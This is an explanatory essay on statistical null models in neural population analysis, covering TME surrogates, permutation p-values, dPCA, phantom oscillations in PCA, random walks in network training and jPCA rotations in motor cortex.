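The first difference is that the surrogates can go negative. If a neuron's rate has a mean of 5 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 5, about 16% of its surrogate values will be below zero. With a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation, the figure is about 2%. Setting the negative values to zero would change the statistics that the surrogates are meant to keep. For the first neuron, it would raise the mean to 5.4 and reduce the standard deviation to 4.3. The problem is worst for sparsely firing neurons.

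The second difference is that the three tables don't contain every covariance in the data. As Kalidindi and colleagues put it, TME preserves the covariances across neurons, conditions and time, but not their interactions, which rotations require. The reason follows from the definitions. Suppose that two neurons have the rates, relative to baseline,

neuron 1: cos(*ωt* + *φ*), neuron 2: sin(*ωt* + *φ*),

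where *ω* sets the speed of rotation and *φ* is the starting angle, different in each condition. Suppose also that the starting angles are evenly spaced and the recording covers whole cycles. The population state then moves anticlockwise round a circle in every condition. Changing the sign of neuron 2 makes it move clockwise. This leaves all three tables as they were:

- NeuronCov has equal variances for the two neurons and a covariance of zero in both cases.
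- TimeCov depends only on cos(*ω*(*s* − *t*)), where *s* and *t* are the two moments.
- ConditionCov depends only on the cosine of the difference between the two starting angles.

TME uses only these tables and the means, so it must give clockwise and anticlockwise rotation the same probability, although individual surrogates may rotate by chance. The information about direction is in a different set of covariances, those between one neuron's activity and the other's at a later time. In the anticlockwise data, neuron 1 has a positive covariance with neuron 2 a quarter of a cycle later, while neuron 2 has a negative covariance with neuron 1 a quarter of a cycle later.

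The test ought to detect this when the claim is about rotation, but a much less interesting fact could have the same effect. Two neurons might respond to a sound with the same time course, except that one starts 50 milliseconds after the other. Swapping their time courses would leave the three tables unchanged, so TME surrogates have no consistent order of firing either. Any statistic sensitive to order could then be higher in the recording than in the surrogates, even if the neurons never influence each other and only receive the sound with different delays.

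There are two reasons not to keep these covariances too. First, there would be far too little data to estimate them. For the imaginary recording of 200 neurons and 71 time points, a table covering every pair of neuron–time combinations would contain about 101 million distinct numbers, nearly 100 for each firing rate in the data. Second, a null model that kept these covariances would also keep the rotation, so it couldn't be used to test for rotation.

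### When the test does not reject

A large p-value can have several causes. The structure may be absent. It may be present, but of a kind that the covariances already imply, like the readout from two neurons with the same tuning. The statistic may be insensitive to it. Or there may be too little data for the test to detect it (low power).

Low power was a practical problem for Kalidindi and colleagues, who also wanted to know whether muscle and joint signals rotate. Their simulated arm had only six muscles, while each layer of their network had 500 units. When they randomly picked only as many neurons as there were muscle or joint signals, neural dynamics that had been significant under TME no longer were, even though the same circuit had produced the activity. They concluded that TME was unreliable for fewer than 30 signals.

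A likely reason is that scores from small surrogate datasets vary more, so high scores occur more often by chance. Suppose the recording scores 0.40 and the surrogates average 0.30. If the surrogate scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the p-value is about 0.0004. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the p-value is about 0.16, although the difference between the recording and the surrogate average is the same.

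This makes it risky to compare brain areas by whether each one passes. An area with 300 recorded neurons may pass while one with 20 fails, even if their dynamics are identical. Kalidindi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing muscle and joint signals with 1,000 random samples of neurons, each matched in size to the set of signals. In the simulated push task, the muscle signals were much less rotational than the samples of units (*R*² of 0.02, p < 0.001), while the joint signals were not significantly different from them (0.39, p = 0.12). This comparison is fair, but it tests whether one set of signals is more rotational than another of the same size, whereas TME tests whether a set is more rotational than its own covariances predict.

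The same procedure can check the test's power. If a large population passes the test, the analyst can cut it down to the size of the smaller one and see how often it still passes. If the reduced population rarely passes, a failure in the smaller population means very little.

### Fixing the analysis before counting

The surrogates replace the recording at the point where the analyst computes the means and covariances, so every later step has to run again on each surrogate. Kalidindi and colleagues, for instance, reduced each dataset to six principal components before fitting the rotations. If an analyst reused the recording's six components for surrogate-T datasets of 200 neurons, where no direction is special, those components would capture about 3% of the variance on average. The surrogate's own first six components would always capture at least as much, so reusing the recording's would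 put the surrogates at a disadvantage. The analyst smooths the spikes before computing the covariances, so the surrogates already have the resulting smoothness. Smoothing them again would make them smoother than the data.

The analyst should also choose the summary statistic before seeing the results, because the conclusion can depend on it, as it did for the networks without recurrent connections. Their fits were significant for a linear system restricted to rotation, but not for one without that restriction (p = 0.3 for the push and 0.15 for the reach). The paper gives both results, but someone who tried both and published only one could have claimed either that these networks had dynamics beyond their covariances or that there was no evidence of any. With ten independent statistics and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one is significant when the null hypothesis is true is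 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

With *S* surrogates, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*S* + 1). If the null hypothesis is true, the recording is one more draw from the same distribution as the surrogates. It is equally likely to take any of the *S* + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(*S* + 1). This is why the usual formula adds one to both the number of surrogates that match or exceed the recording and the total number of surrogates.

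| Surrogates | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

Elsayed and Cunningham report P < 0.001 for some results that rest on 100 or 200 surrogates. Counting surrogates supports only P < 0.01 with 100 and P < 0.005 with 200. The reported value would have to come from dividing a count of zero by the number of surrogates, or from fitting a curve to the null distribution and using its tail, which makes the value depend on the choice of curve. The results are still significant at the usual 0.05 level, so this affects how strong the evidence looks more than the conclusions it supports.

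Dividing by *S* without adding one does more harm when the threshold is strict. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the true rate of false alarms is then

(⌊*Sα*⌋ + 1) / (*S* + 1),

where *α* is the intended rate and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 100 surrogates and an intended rate of 0.001, the true rate is 1/101, about ten times too high. Their example comes from genetics, where a study might test 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, around 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these will survive any correction for multiple testing. A neuroscientist who tests thousands of neurons one by one could make the same mistake.

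Adding one is justified for controlling false alarms, because a false alarm is by definition a rejection when the null hypothesis is true, and the real score then has the same distribution as the permuted scores. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes Pesarin and Salmaso's objection that the real score doesn't belong among the permuted scores when the null hypothesis is false. Brainder nevertheless considers the corrected formula the most adequate one for practical problems.

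The ranking argument assumes that the surrogates come from the true null distribution, but TME estimates its distribution from the recording being tested. Its p-values are therefore approximate, however many surrogates the analyst draws. Drawing more surrogates does make them more stable. For a p-value near 0.05, the standard error from random sampling is about 0.02 with 100 surrogates and 0.007 with 1,000, so a p-value of 0.04 from 100 surrogates could easily be above 0.05 in another run.

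### Choices that surrogates inherit

Some decisions affect both the recording and the surrogates, and adding more surrogates cannot correct their effects. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries discusses how seemingly innocuous choices can change conclusions about the number of dimensions in neural activity.

Humphries points out that narrower time bins generally make neurons look less correlated and their activity higher-dimensional. The effect can be large even in a simple model where two neurons each fire randomly at an average of 10 spikes per second, with a shared, slowly changing rate whose standard deviation is 5 spikes per second. The correlation between their spike counts in bins of width *δ* seconds is 25*δ*/(10 + 25*δ*), which is 0.02 for bins of 10 milliseconds, 0.20 for 100 milliseconds and 0.71 for one second. The best single readout would capture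 51%, 60% and 86% of the variance respectively. Matched surrogates keep whatever correlation the bins produce, so their shares would be about the same. Comparing the data with them would correctly prevent the analyst from treating 86% as a discovery, but the comparison can't show which bin width suits the neurons.

The dimension count also depends on the method. PCA is linear, so it counts the dimensions of the flat space that contains the activity. If the activity lies on a curved surface within that space, the surface can have far fewer dimensions. Humphries gives the example of neurons that track the direction of an animal's head. Their joint activity moves around a loop, which is one-dimensional but may span many linear dimensions. A low count from PCA is therefore evidence of low-dimensional activity, but a high count is poor evidence against it.

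What counts as "low" dimensionality is open to interpretation. In a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex that Humphries discusses, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance that neurons reliably shared. The original paper called this high-dimensional, but Humphries notes that 128 is roughly 1% of the possible number, which someone else could reasonably call low. Anaesthesia can also reduce the apparent number of dimensions, because most anaesthetics make neurons switch between active and silent periods together. A surrogate dataset would reproduce the resulting correlations, so the test would take them as given.

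### Is tuning the simpler fact?

Humphries distinguishes two reasons for using methods like PCA: the weak principle, that they are convenient for summarising complicated data, and the strong principle, that they reveal the signals the circuit computes with. A pattern that fails to exceed its surrogates can still be useful under the weak principle. For instance, a readout that follows directly from tuning may work well for decoding a movement. Claims under the strong principle, however, need a matched control.

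Yet the strong principle also supports the objection that tuning may result from the circuit. Humphries writes that, in its most extreme form, the principle implies that coding in single neurons is a side effect of coding by the population. A neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left would do so because it contributes strongly to the population activity that represents "left", not because it is tuned to left turns in its own right. MacLean and Hatsopoulos place theories of population coding on a spectrum, with codes built from the tuning of single neurons at one end.

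The cosine tuning of neurons in a reaching task shows why a recording alone can't settle this. Suppose the population has just two underlying signals, cos *θ* and sin *θ*, where *θ* is the direction of the reach, and that neuron *n* receives them with weights *a* and *b*. Its rate relative to baseline is

*a* cos *θ* + *b* sin *θ* = √(*a*² + *b*²) × cos(*θ* − *p*),

where *p* is the direction with coordinates (*a*, *b*). Every neuron therefore has a cosine tuning curve with its own height and preferred direction. Starting from the other end, any collection of neurons with cosine tuning curves has activity that varies along at most two dimensions. The two descriptions are the same equation, so they predict the same firing rates and the same covariances, and no surrogate test can favour one over the other.

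Elsayed and Cunningham answer the objection by saying that their method doesn't address which feature is more fundamental. This is a sound defence, but it also limits what a negative result can show. If a pattern is no stronger in the data than in the surrogates, the analyst can conclude that it adds nothing detectable to the tuning and correlations. Showing that the pattern is merely a byproduct of them requires an intervention, such as removing the recurrent connections from a network or silencing the input to a brain area, because that is a claim about causes.

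## Do readouts of task variables exceed what single-neuron tuning predicts?

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to both a stimulus and a decision. This mixed selectivity makes them hard to interpret one by one, so researchers look for readouts that separate the variables. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys. Each monkey felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, then pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency.

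A common approach is to average the firing rates of neurons significantly tuned to a variable. Two such readouts, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, together captured only 23% of the variance in firing rates, while the first six principal components captured 69%. But PCA doesn't use the task variables, so its components can mix stimulus and decision, as single neurons do.

### How demixed PCA finds a readout for each variable

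Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), the method that Kobak and colleagues propose, first splits the recording into parts by averaging. The average over all conditions gives a part that depends only on time. Averaging over the decisions and subtracting the time part gives the stimulus part, and averaging over the stimuli instead gives the decision part. A further part depends on the combination of stimulus and decision, and the rest is noise. For each part *p*, dPCA then finds the matrices *D*ₚ and *F*ₚ that minimise

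‖*X*ₚ − *F*ₚ *D*ₚ *X*‖²,

where *X* is the full recording and *X*ₚ is the part in question. *D*ₚ contains the weights of the readouts, and *F*ₚ converts the readouts back into a rate for every neuron. A good decision readout therefore takes in the full, mixed activity and reproduces only the decision part of it. Ordinary PCA tries to reproduce *X* itself, and uses the same weights in both directions.

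The outcome can look like a collective code, because the population contains a clean decision signal that few single neurons carry cleanly. Yet random tuning is enough to produce one. Suppose that neuron *n* fires at *a*ₙ*s* + *b*ₙ*d* relative to its baseline, where *s* is the stimulus, *d* is the decision, and all the coefficients are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and the same spread. Weighting each neuron by its own *a*ₙ and adding up gives

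(Σ *a*ₙ²) × *s* + (Σ *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) × *d*.

Every term in the first sum is positive, while those in the second mostly cancel, so the second sum is typically about 1/√*N* times the size of the first. The decision therefore leaks into the stimulus readout at about 4% of the stimulus's strength with 571 neurons, and about 7% with 217. Neurons don't need to coordinate with one another for the leakage to be this small, or for better weights to remove it.

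Kobak and colleagues combined neurons recorded over many separate sessions, so a readout from such data can only draw on how each neuron responded in its own session.

### The prefrontal test

Elsayed and Cunningham applied their matched controls to recordings from two macaques performing the vibration task, with 571 neurons from one animal and 217 from the other. The twelve conditions combined six frequencies of the first vibration with two decisions. For each variable, they measured the variance that the top readout captured during the part of the trial concerned with that variable, and compared it with the values from 200 surrogates.

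The decision readout exceeded surrogate-TNC, which keeps the covariances across times, neurons and conditions. The P value was below 0.001 in all comparisons but one, where it was 0.015, meaning that only two or three of the 200 surrogates did as well as the recording.

The stimulus readout did not capture significantly more stimulus variance than readouts from surrogate-TNC data (P values between 0.28 and 0.72). Low power is unlikely to explain this, because the same neurons gave a clear result for the decision. The stimulus readout did exceed surrogate-T and surrogate-TN, so an analyst who had stopped at either of those controls would have reported a significant population code for the stimulus.

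Surrogate-TN and surrogate-TNC differ only in the covariance across conditions, so that is where the strength of the stimulus readout must come from. The link is quite direct. Activity can vary across twelve conditions in twelve independent patterns: one is the same in every condition, five depend only on the stimulus, one depends only on the decision, and five depend on the combination. These are the same four parts that dPCA separates. ConditionCov fixes the total variance of each part, summed over all neurons and times. For the decision, apart from the mean rates that every surrogate keeps anyway,

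decision variance = (sum of the entries for two conditions with the same decision − sum of the entries for two conditions with different decisions) / 12,

where the sums cover all 144 entries of the table. The stimulus variance follows from the same table in a similar way.

The table also shows that similar frequencies evoke similar responses. If most neurons' rates rise or fall steadily with frequency, one of the five stimulus patterns will contain nearly all the stimulus variance in both the data and the surrogates, so a single readout can capture most of it in either. The neurons' tuning to frequency, together with their usual smoothness and correlations, is therefore enough to explain the strength of the stimulus readout.

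The same arithmetic applies to the shares of variance that dPCA studies often report. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, for example, used dPCA to describe how much of the variance in a prefrontal population depends on the task, the target's location and the combination of the two. These total shares are a useful description of tuning, but they can't be evidence of anything beyond it, because a control that keeps ConditionCov reproduces them on average.

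### Why the decision signal behaves differently

The decision readout could exceed the control even though ConditionCov also fixes the total decision variance, probably because of timing. ConditionCov sums over the whole trial, so it doesn't fix when the decision signal occurs. TimeCov fixes when activity varies, but not which variable makes it vary. The decision signal is brief because the monkey can't decide until the second vibration, whereas the monkey has to remember the first frequency through the three-second delay.

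Consider an idealised trial with six equal periods, leaving differences between neurons aside. The stimulus contributes a variance of 2 in every period, and the decision contributes 2 in the last period only. The totals are then 2 for each of the first five periods and 4 for the last, and 12 for the stimulus and 2 for the decision. TME uses only these totals. Making the product of the twelve separate variances as large as possible, as in the small case solved by hand earlier, gives the following averages:

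| Source of variance | Recording | TME surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, in each of the first five periods | 2 | 1.67 |
| Stimulus, in the last period | 2 | 3.63 |
| Decision, in each of the first five periods | 0 | 0.33 |
| Decision, in the last period | 2 | 0.37 |

In the surrogates, the decision variance is almost evenly spread over the trial. In the last period, the recording has 5.5 times as much decision variance as the average surrogate. In the first period, it has only 1.2 times as much stimulus variance, a difference that random variation between surrogates could easily hide.

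A neuron that distinguishes the two decisions only after the second vibration has ordinary tuning that changes over time. If every neuron did this independently of the others, the population could still exceed surrogate-TNC. So although Elsayed and Cunningham's result rules out the three covariance tables as a full explanation of the decision readout, it doesn't rule out single-neuron tuning in the wider sense that includes when a neuron responds.

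An analyst could check this by making the surrogates from the decision period alone, so that the tables contain the decision signal at full strength. At any one moment, two decisions differ by one vector, the difference in each neuron's rate, and a single readout can always capture all of it. The analyst would still need to test whether this vector stays the same from one moment to the next, so that a fixed readout keeps working.

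### Value and choice in orbitofrontal cortex

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) later tested this kind of stability in orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. Two monkeys saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. To accept it, a monkey had to keep its eyes on a point for 4 seconds (one monkey) or 6.5 seconds (the other). It could reject the offer at any time by looking away. The researchers recorded 68 units in the first monkey and 342 in the second, where a unit is a single neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't tell apart.

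The researchers fitted each unit's firing rate with three variables: the size of the offer, the choice to accept or reject, and the expected reward, which is the offer size if the monkey accepts and zero if it doesn't. The fitted coefficients for one variable across all units are the weights of its readout. One set of readouts had fixed weights for the whole trial. The weights for the offer came from the first half second, and those for the other two variables came from the period after it. They also required these readouts to be at right angles to one another.

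Kimmel and colleagues scored each fixed readout as the variance it captured times its squared correlation with the intended variable. They compared this score with those of 10,000 random readouts of the same recording. They chose random weights that favoured directions in which the population's activity varies most, rather than choosing evenly from all directions. This makes a large difference when neurons are correlated. For two neurons with a correlation of 0.98, it raises the average variance captured by a random readout from 50% to about 90%.

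All three readouts exceeded the random ones during the periods when their variables mattered. The P values are not corrected for the number of time bins, but a more serious limit is that the real readouts were fitted to their variables by regression, while the random ones were not fitted to anything. A population with random mixed selectivity would also pass this test. Suppose a large population carries ten unrelated signals of equal strength, one of them the offer size, and each signal reaches every neuron with a random weight. Regression would recover nearly all of the offer signal, while a random readout would capture at least half as much only about 1.5% of the time. The result shows that the readouts are better than arbitrary ones, but not whether they exceed what the tuning of the units predicts.

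The study's claim that the variables are separable is similarly modest. Kimmel and colleagues tested whether the weights for two variables were less correlated than they would be if the two readouts were identical except for noise. The weights were much less correlated, but independent random tuning would almost guarantee that too.

A readout can also be clean without contributing to the animal's decision. The choice readout did not separate accepted from rejected offers until about 2 seconds after the offer, while the median rejection came at 0.92 seconds in one monkey and 1.3 seconds in the other. Kimmel and colleagues concluded that the readout probably reflected the choice rather than predicting it.

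To test whether the readout was stable, they fitted a new one in every 200-millisecond bin and measured the angle between readouts from different times. A small angle means that the same units contribute in nearly the same proportions. Smooth firing rates limit how fast a readout can turn, and correlations between neurons limit the directions it can turn in, so some stability is inevitable. They therefore compared the data with surrogate-TN, which keeps both features but contains no tuning to the task.

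Most of the readouts were more stable than the surrogates at P < 0.01:

- The readout for offer size was stable for about half a second around the offer. A different and weaker one then replaced it and lasted about 3 seconds.
- The readout for choice was stable from about 1.5 seconds to the end of the trial.
- The readout for expected reward was stable after about 1 second in one monkey. In the other, it reached significance only occasionally.

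The abrupt change in the readout for offer size is perhaps the most interesting of these results, because a downstream circuit with fixed weights that suited the first half second would respond very little to the same information later. The significance of the stable periods is less certain, because the researchers chose the periods where the readouts looked most alike in the real data, then measured the surrogates over those same periods. Searching each surrogate for its own most stable period would have been fairer.

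The control also leaves out the covariance across conditions, which explained the stimulus readout in prefrontal cortex. Adding it could affect stability too. In the TME formula, a condition pattern with a lot of variance has a small multiplier. This gives the differences between the time multipliers and between the neuron multipliers more effect, so more of that pattern's variance goes to the slowest time courses and the strongest neuron patterns. A variable that accounts for much of the variance across conditions should therefore have a steadier readout in surrogate-TNC than in surrogate-TN. Kimmel and colleagues found steadier readouts than smoothness and correlations between neurons predict, but some of that steadiness may come from the units' tuning to offers and choices.

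## Why does principal component analysis find oscillations in smooth data?

The principal components of smooth data often look like sine waves even if no neuron oscillates. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) traced this effect to smoothness in time or space and to shifts, where many signals have the same shape but occur at different times or places. Both properties are common in data.

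These properties are so common that the effect is hard to avoid. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, describes slow change over time and space as nearly universal. Shinn's code for the paper's figures, released in 2024 as *figures from pca paper*, uses brain scans, recordings from monkeys and simulated noise in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones.

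### Why smoothness produces sine waves

In a recording of many neurons in a single condition, each principal component has a time course that is an eigenvector of the matrix of covariances between time points. Multiplying the matrix by this time course gives the same time course scaled by a number, the eigenvalue.

Suppose that the covariance between moments *s* and *t* depends only on the lag between them, so that it equals *c*(*s* − *t*). Multiplying this table by a cosine gives

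Σ *c*(*s* − *t*) × cos(*ωt*) = [Σ *c*(*u*) × cos(*ωu*)] × cos(*ωs*),

where the first sum is over all moments *t* and the second is over all lags *u*. The sine terms cancel because a lag of *u* and a lag of −*u* have the same covariance. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine. Their eigenvalue is the sum in square brackets, which measures how strongly the data vary at that frequency.

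This is exact for a recording whose end joins its beginning, and approximate for real recordings. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result in physics, connecting the eigenvalues for a system that looks the same from every point of a lattice to its Fourier transform.

Smooth data vary little at high frequencies, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and are the first components. For example, if many neurons each have one second of pure noise, with the end of the second joined to its start, the noise can be smoothed with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 50 milliseconds. After each neuron's mean is removed, the sine and cosine waves with one, two and three cycles explain 86% of the variance, even though the noise had no preferred frequency and the filter only weakened the fast fluctuations.

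A sine and a cosine of the same frequency trace a circle when plotted against each other, which is one reason the rotations in motor cortex need a control for smoothness.

The same argument applies to space. Dyer and Kording point out that PCA of natural images, where nearby pixels tend to be alike, also gives Fourier components. Geneticists had a similar problem with maps. According to *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found periodic patterns when they applied PCA to human genes in a 1994 book, but PCA seems to produce such patterns from this kind of data in general.

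### Shifted signals

Now suppose that each neuron fires one brief burst, and that the bursts are spread evenly over the recording. Two moments covary if the same neurons tend to be active at both, so the covariance is again a function of the lag between them, and the components are again sine waves.

PCA can find oscillations in shifted copies of a signal even when the signal isn't smooth. Konstantin (2012) generated a jagged sequence of 250 numbers by repeating each of 50 random values five times in a row. He made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount and applied PCA. The components were sine waves at the original sequence's strongest frequencies.

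Small shifts have a related effect, which Kobak and colleagues explain with a Taylor expansion. If a response *f* occurs a short time *τ* late, then

*f*(*t* − *τ*) ≈ *f*(*t*) − *τ* × *f*′(*t*) + (*τ*²/2) × *f*″(*t*),

where *f*′ and *f*″ are the first and second derivatives. PCA has to describe the late responses by adding multiples of these derivatives to the original shape. If *f* is a bell-shaped bump, *f*′ has a peak and a trough, and *f*″ has a trough between two peaks. The components therefore look like waves of increasing frequency.

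The variance of these extra components depends on the size of the shifts. For a Gaussian bump with normally distributed shifts, before subtracting any means, the second component has about 4% as much variance as the first when the standard deviation of the shifts is 30% of the bump's, and 27% as much when the two standard deviations are equal. A modest spread in response times can therefore add a component that looks like a separate process.

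Dyer and Kording suggest that a convolutional model, which can detect a pattern wherever it occurs, may describe such data more meaningfully. They also warn that more flexible methods can find structure that isn't there, so these methods still need a null model.

### The random walk

A random walk gives the clearest example, because it is possible to calculate its components exactly. At each step, the system adds a random vector to its previous position:

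*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1) + *ξ*(*t*).

The steps *ξ* are independent and average to zero, so the walk has no rhythm or consistent direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA finds in a walk with far more dimensions than steps. It builds on a 2017 paper by Moore and Ahmed that applied the idea to the evolution of influenza.

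Because the walk spreads out over time, its covariance doesn't depend only on the lag. But the differences between successive positions are just the independent steps, and this is enough to find the eigenvectors. After centring, which subtracts each dimension's average over time, the table of covariances is the inverse of an operation that takes differences twice. Away from the two ends, this operation turns a time course *u* into

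2*u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 1) − *u*(*t* + 1).

Applied to cos(π*k*(*t* − ½)/*n*), where *n* is the number of positions and *k* is a whole number, it returns the same cosine times 2(1 − cos(π*k*/*n*)). This also holds at the ends, where one neighbour is missing. The covariance table has the same cosines as eigenvectors, with the inverse eigenvalues:

λ*ₖ* = 1 / (2(1 − cos(π*k*/*n*))) ≈ *n*² / (π²*k*²).

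The approximation is good when *k* is much smaller than *n*. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to about *n*²/6. Component *k* is therefore a cosine with *k* half-cycles, and its share of the variance is

6 / (π²*k*²).

| Component | Half-cycles | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |

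Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same formula differently. They mistakenly divide by the total variance of the uncentred data, which is three times the correct value, but requiring the shares to add up to one then corrects the error. Centring still matters, because without it the first component would be a quarter of a sine wave and would explain 81% of the variance.

Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula. Three components explain 83% of the variance, even though the walk moves in a new direction at nearly every step and its first component doesn't correspond to any preferred direction. An analyst who saw the 83% might wrongly conclude that the system is confined to a few dimensions.

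### Horseshoes and Lissajous curves

Researchers often plot the first component against the second. For a random walk, the first is proportional to *x* = cos *θ* and the second to *y* = cos 2*θ*, where *θ* increases from 0 to π over the walk. A standard identity then gives

*y* = 2*x*² − 1,

which is a parabola. A common name for this shape is the horseshoe, as in the title of Lewis and Menzies's *Vibrational spectra, principal components analysis and the horseshoe effect* (2015). Plotting the second component against the third gives a loop with two crossing tails, rather like a simple drawing of a fish. All these shapes are Lissajous curves, the paths of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and at another vertically.

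The typical step size of the walk never changes, and nothing special happens at its midpoint. In such a plot, however, the system seems to head in one direction and then change course halfway through. It also seems to speed up and slow down, because the middle half of the walk covers 71% of the range of the first component.

A pure random walk is an extreme case for neural data, because firing rates usually return to a baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk with a pull towards the origin, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

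*x*(*t*) = (1 − *α*) × *x*(*t* − 1) + *ξ*(*t*).

With *α* = 0 this is the original walk, and with *α* = 1 every position is independent of the last. The pull spreads the variance over more components. With *α* = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the first component explains about 19% of the variance instead of 61%. A recording much shorter than the time activity takes to return to baseline will still look like a random walk.

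### Training trajectories of neural networks

Machine learning researchers found the same curves when they visualised how artificial neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, so the parameters trace a path through a space with millions of dimensions. Lorch (2016) proposed applying PCA to this path. Li and colleagues (2018) noted that the first two components contained most of the path's variance, which might suggest that training takes place in a very small part of the space.

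Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two real training runs with their random walks. In one, a simple linear model learned to classify small images. In the other, ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. Running PCA on all the network's parameters was infeasible, so they first projected the parameters onto 30,000 random directions. They analysed 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end of training, as well as every hundredth step of the whole run.

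The ResNet's path in the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk, with the same parabola and Lissajous curves. Its variances also matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's variance was too large, particularly at the end. This excess suggests that the network moved in a consistent direction over long stretches of training.

Random steps alone give the first principal component 61% of the variance. A moderate, steady drift that carries the system as far as its random steps typically do raises that share to about 74%. A low number of dimensions is therefore poor evidence about training, but a first component well above 61% is evidence of a drift.

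The linear model's path was more directed than a random walk at the start of training. By the middle, it looked more like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, wandering at a fixed distance from the best solution. So a random walk doesn't describe every training run, and the right description can change as a model trains.

### A turning point can still mean something

*the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to transformers, the networks behind language models. The post argues that if a transformer's activations move from layer to layer like a random walk, the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. That is right about the direction of movement, but a random walk can still contain information about how fast the activations move.

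Suppose the steps are three times as large during the first quarter of a recording as during the rest. Solving the eigenvector problem again for a long walk gives a second component that turns after exactly one quarter of the time, when the step size changes. By then the system has completed half of its total path, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. The first three components still explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the plot is still a horseshoe, though lopsided.

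The turning points of a Lissajous-like curve may therefore still be meaningful. In a system that develops in stages, the turning point may mark the middle of that development, even if this is far from the middle of the recording. The analyst should look at when the turning point occurs, since its existence alone provides very little information.

An early turning point may also have a mundane explanation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that their models' paths over all of training resembled a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. Such a walk would turn early without going through distinct stages.

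### Which null model separates the cases?

To test a turning point, the analyst can compare the data with random walks that keep the length of every recorded step but randomise its direction. If the walks turn at the same time as the data, the step lengths are enough to explain the turning point. A clear difference in timing means that the directions matter too. For a claim about low dimensionality or drift, the analyst can compare the first component's share of the variance with its share in simulated random walks. These walks should have the same number of steps and dimensions as the data, because the 61% figure holds only when there are many more dimensions than steps.

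Surrogate-T datasets keep the covariance across time, so with enough neurons their components will have nearly the same time courses as the recording's. This shows that the wave-like shapes need no coordination between neurons. However, if every neuron oscillated at 5 Hz, the covariance across time would contain that rhythm and the surrogates would oscillate too, so comparing the recording with them can't distinguish a phantom oscillation from a real one.

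That distinction requires surrogates that are as smooth as the data but have no preferred frequency. Climate scientists developed a test with such surrogates in the 1990s. In *Monte Carlo SSA*, Allen and Smith used coloured noise, which is random but stronger at some frequencies than at others, as the null model for a version of PCA that works on time-shifted copies of a signal. They concluded that earlier analyses had considerably overestimated the evidence for slow oscillations in two historical temperature records. The test still found several highly significant oscillations in an index of the Southern Oscillation, the seesaw in air pressure linked to El Niño.

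Cross-validation cannot replace this kind of control, because new trials from the same neurons will be just as smooth, and the phantom components will reappear and explain the held-out data well. Changing the recording length is more informative. In a random walk, the first component always fits half a cycle into the window, so its period is two seconds in a one-second window and one second in a half-second window, whereas a real 5 Hz oscillation has a period of 0.2 seconds in both.

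## Are the rotations in motor cortex more than a sequence of smooth responses?

Many neuroscientists have thought that a neuron's firing rate in motor cortex represents some feature of movement, such as the velocity of the hand or the force in a muscle. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues argued that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, whose activity at one moment largely determines its activity at the next. In their account, preparing a reach puts the population in a starting state. When the movement begins, the state rotates in the same direction for every reach, and the brain builds its commands to the muscles from the resulting rhythms. They fit muscle activity with a sum of two oscillations, using the same two frequencies for every reach, and the fits correlated with the muscle activity at 0.97 or more.

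A simpler explanation is that the neurons respond smoothly and peak one after another, in the same order for every reach. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, argue that such a sequence is enough to make the population's state rotate, even if the neurons don't influence one another.

### How jPCA finds a rotation

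Churchland and colleagues found the rotations with a method they called jPCA. It starts from firing rates averaged over trials. At each moment, it subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions, so that only differences between conditions remain. It then reduces the population to its first six principal components and looks for a matrix *M* that predicts how the state *x*, the list of the six components' values, changes:

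rate of change of *x* = *M* *x*.

jPCA requires *M* to be skew-symmetric, which means that the entry in row *i* and column *j* is minus the entry in row *j* and column *i*. With two components, this leaves a single free number *ω*:

rate of change of *x*₁ = −*ωx*₂, rate of change of *x*₂ = *ωx*₁.

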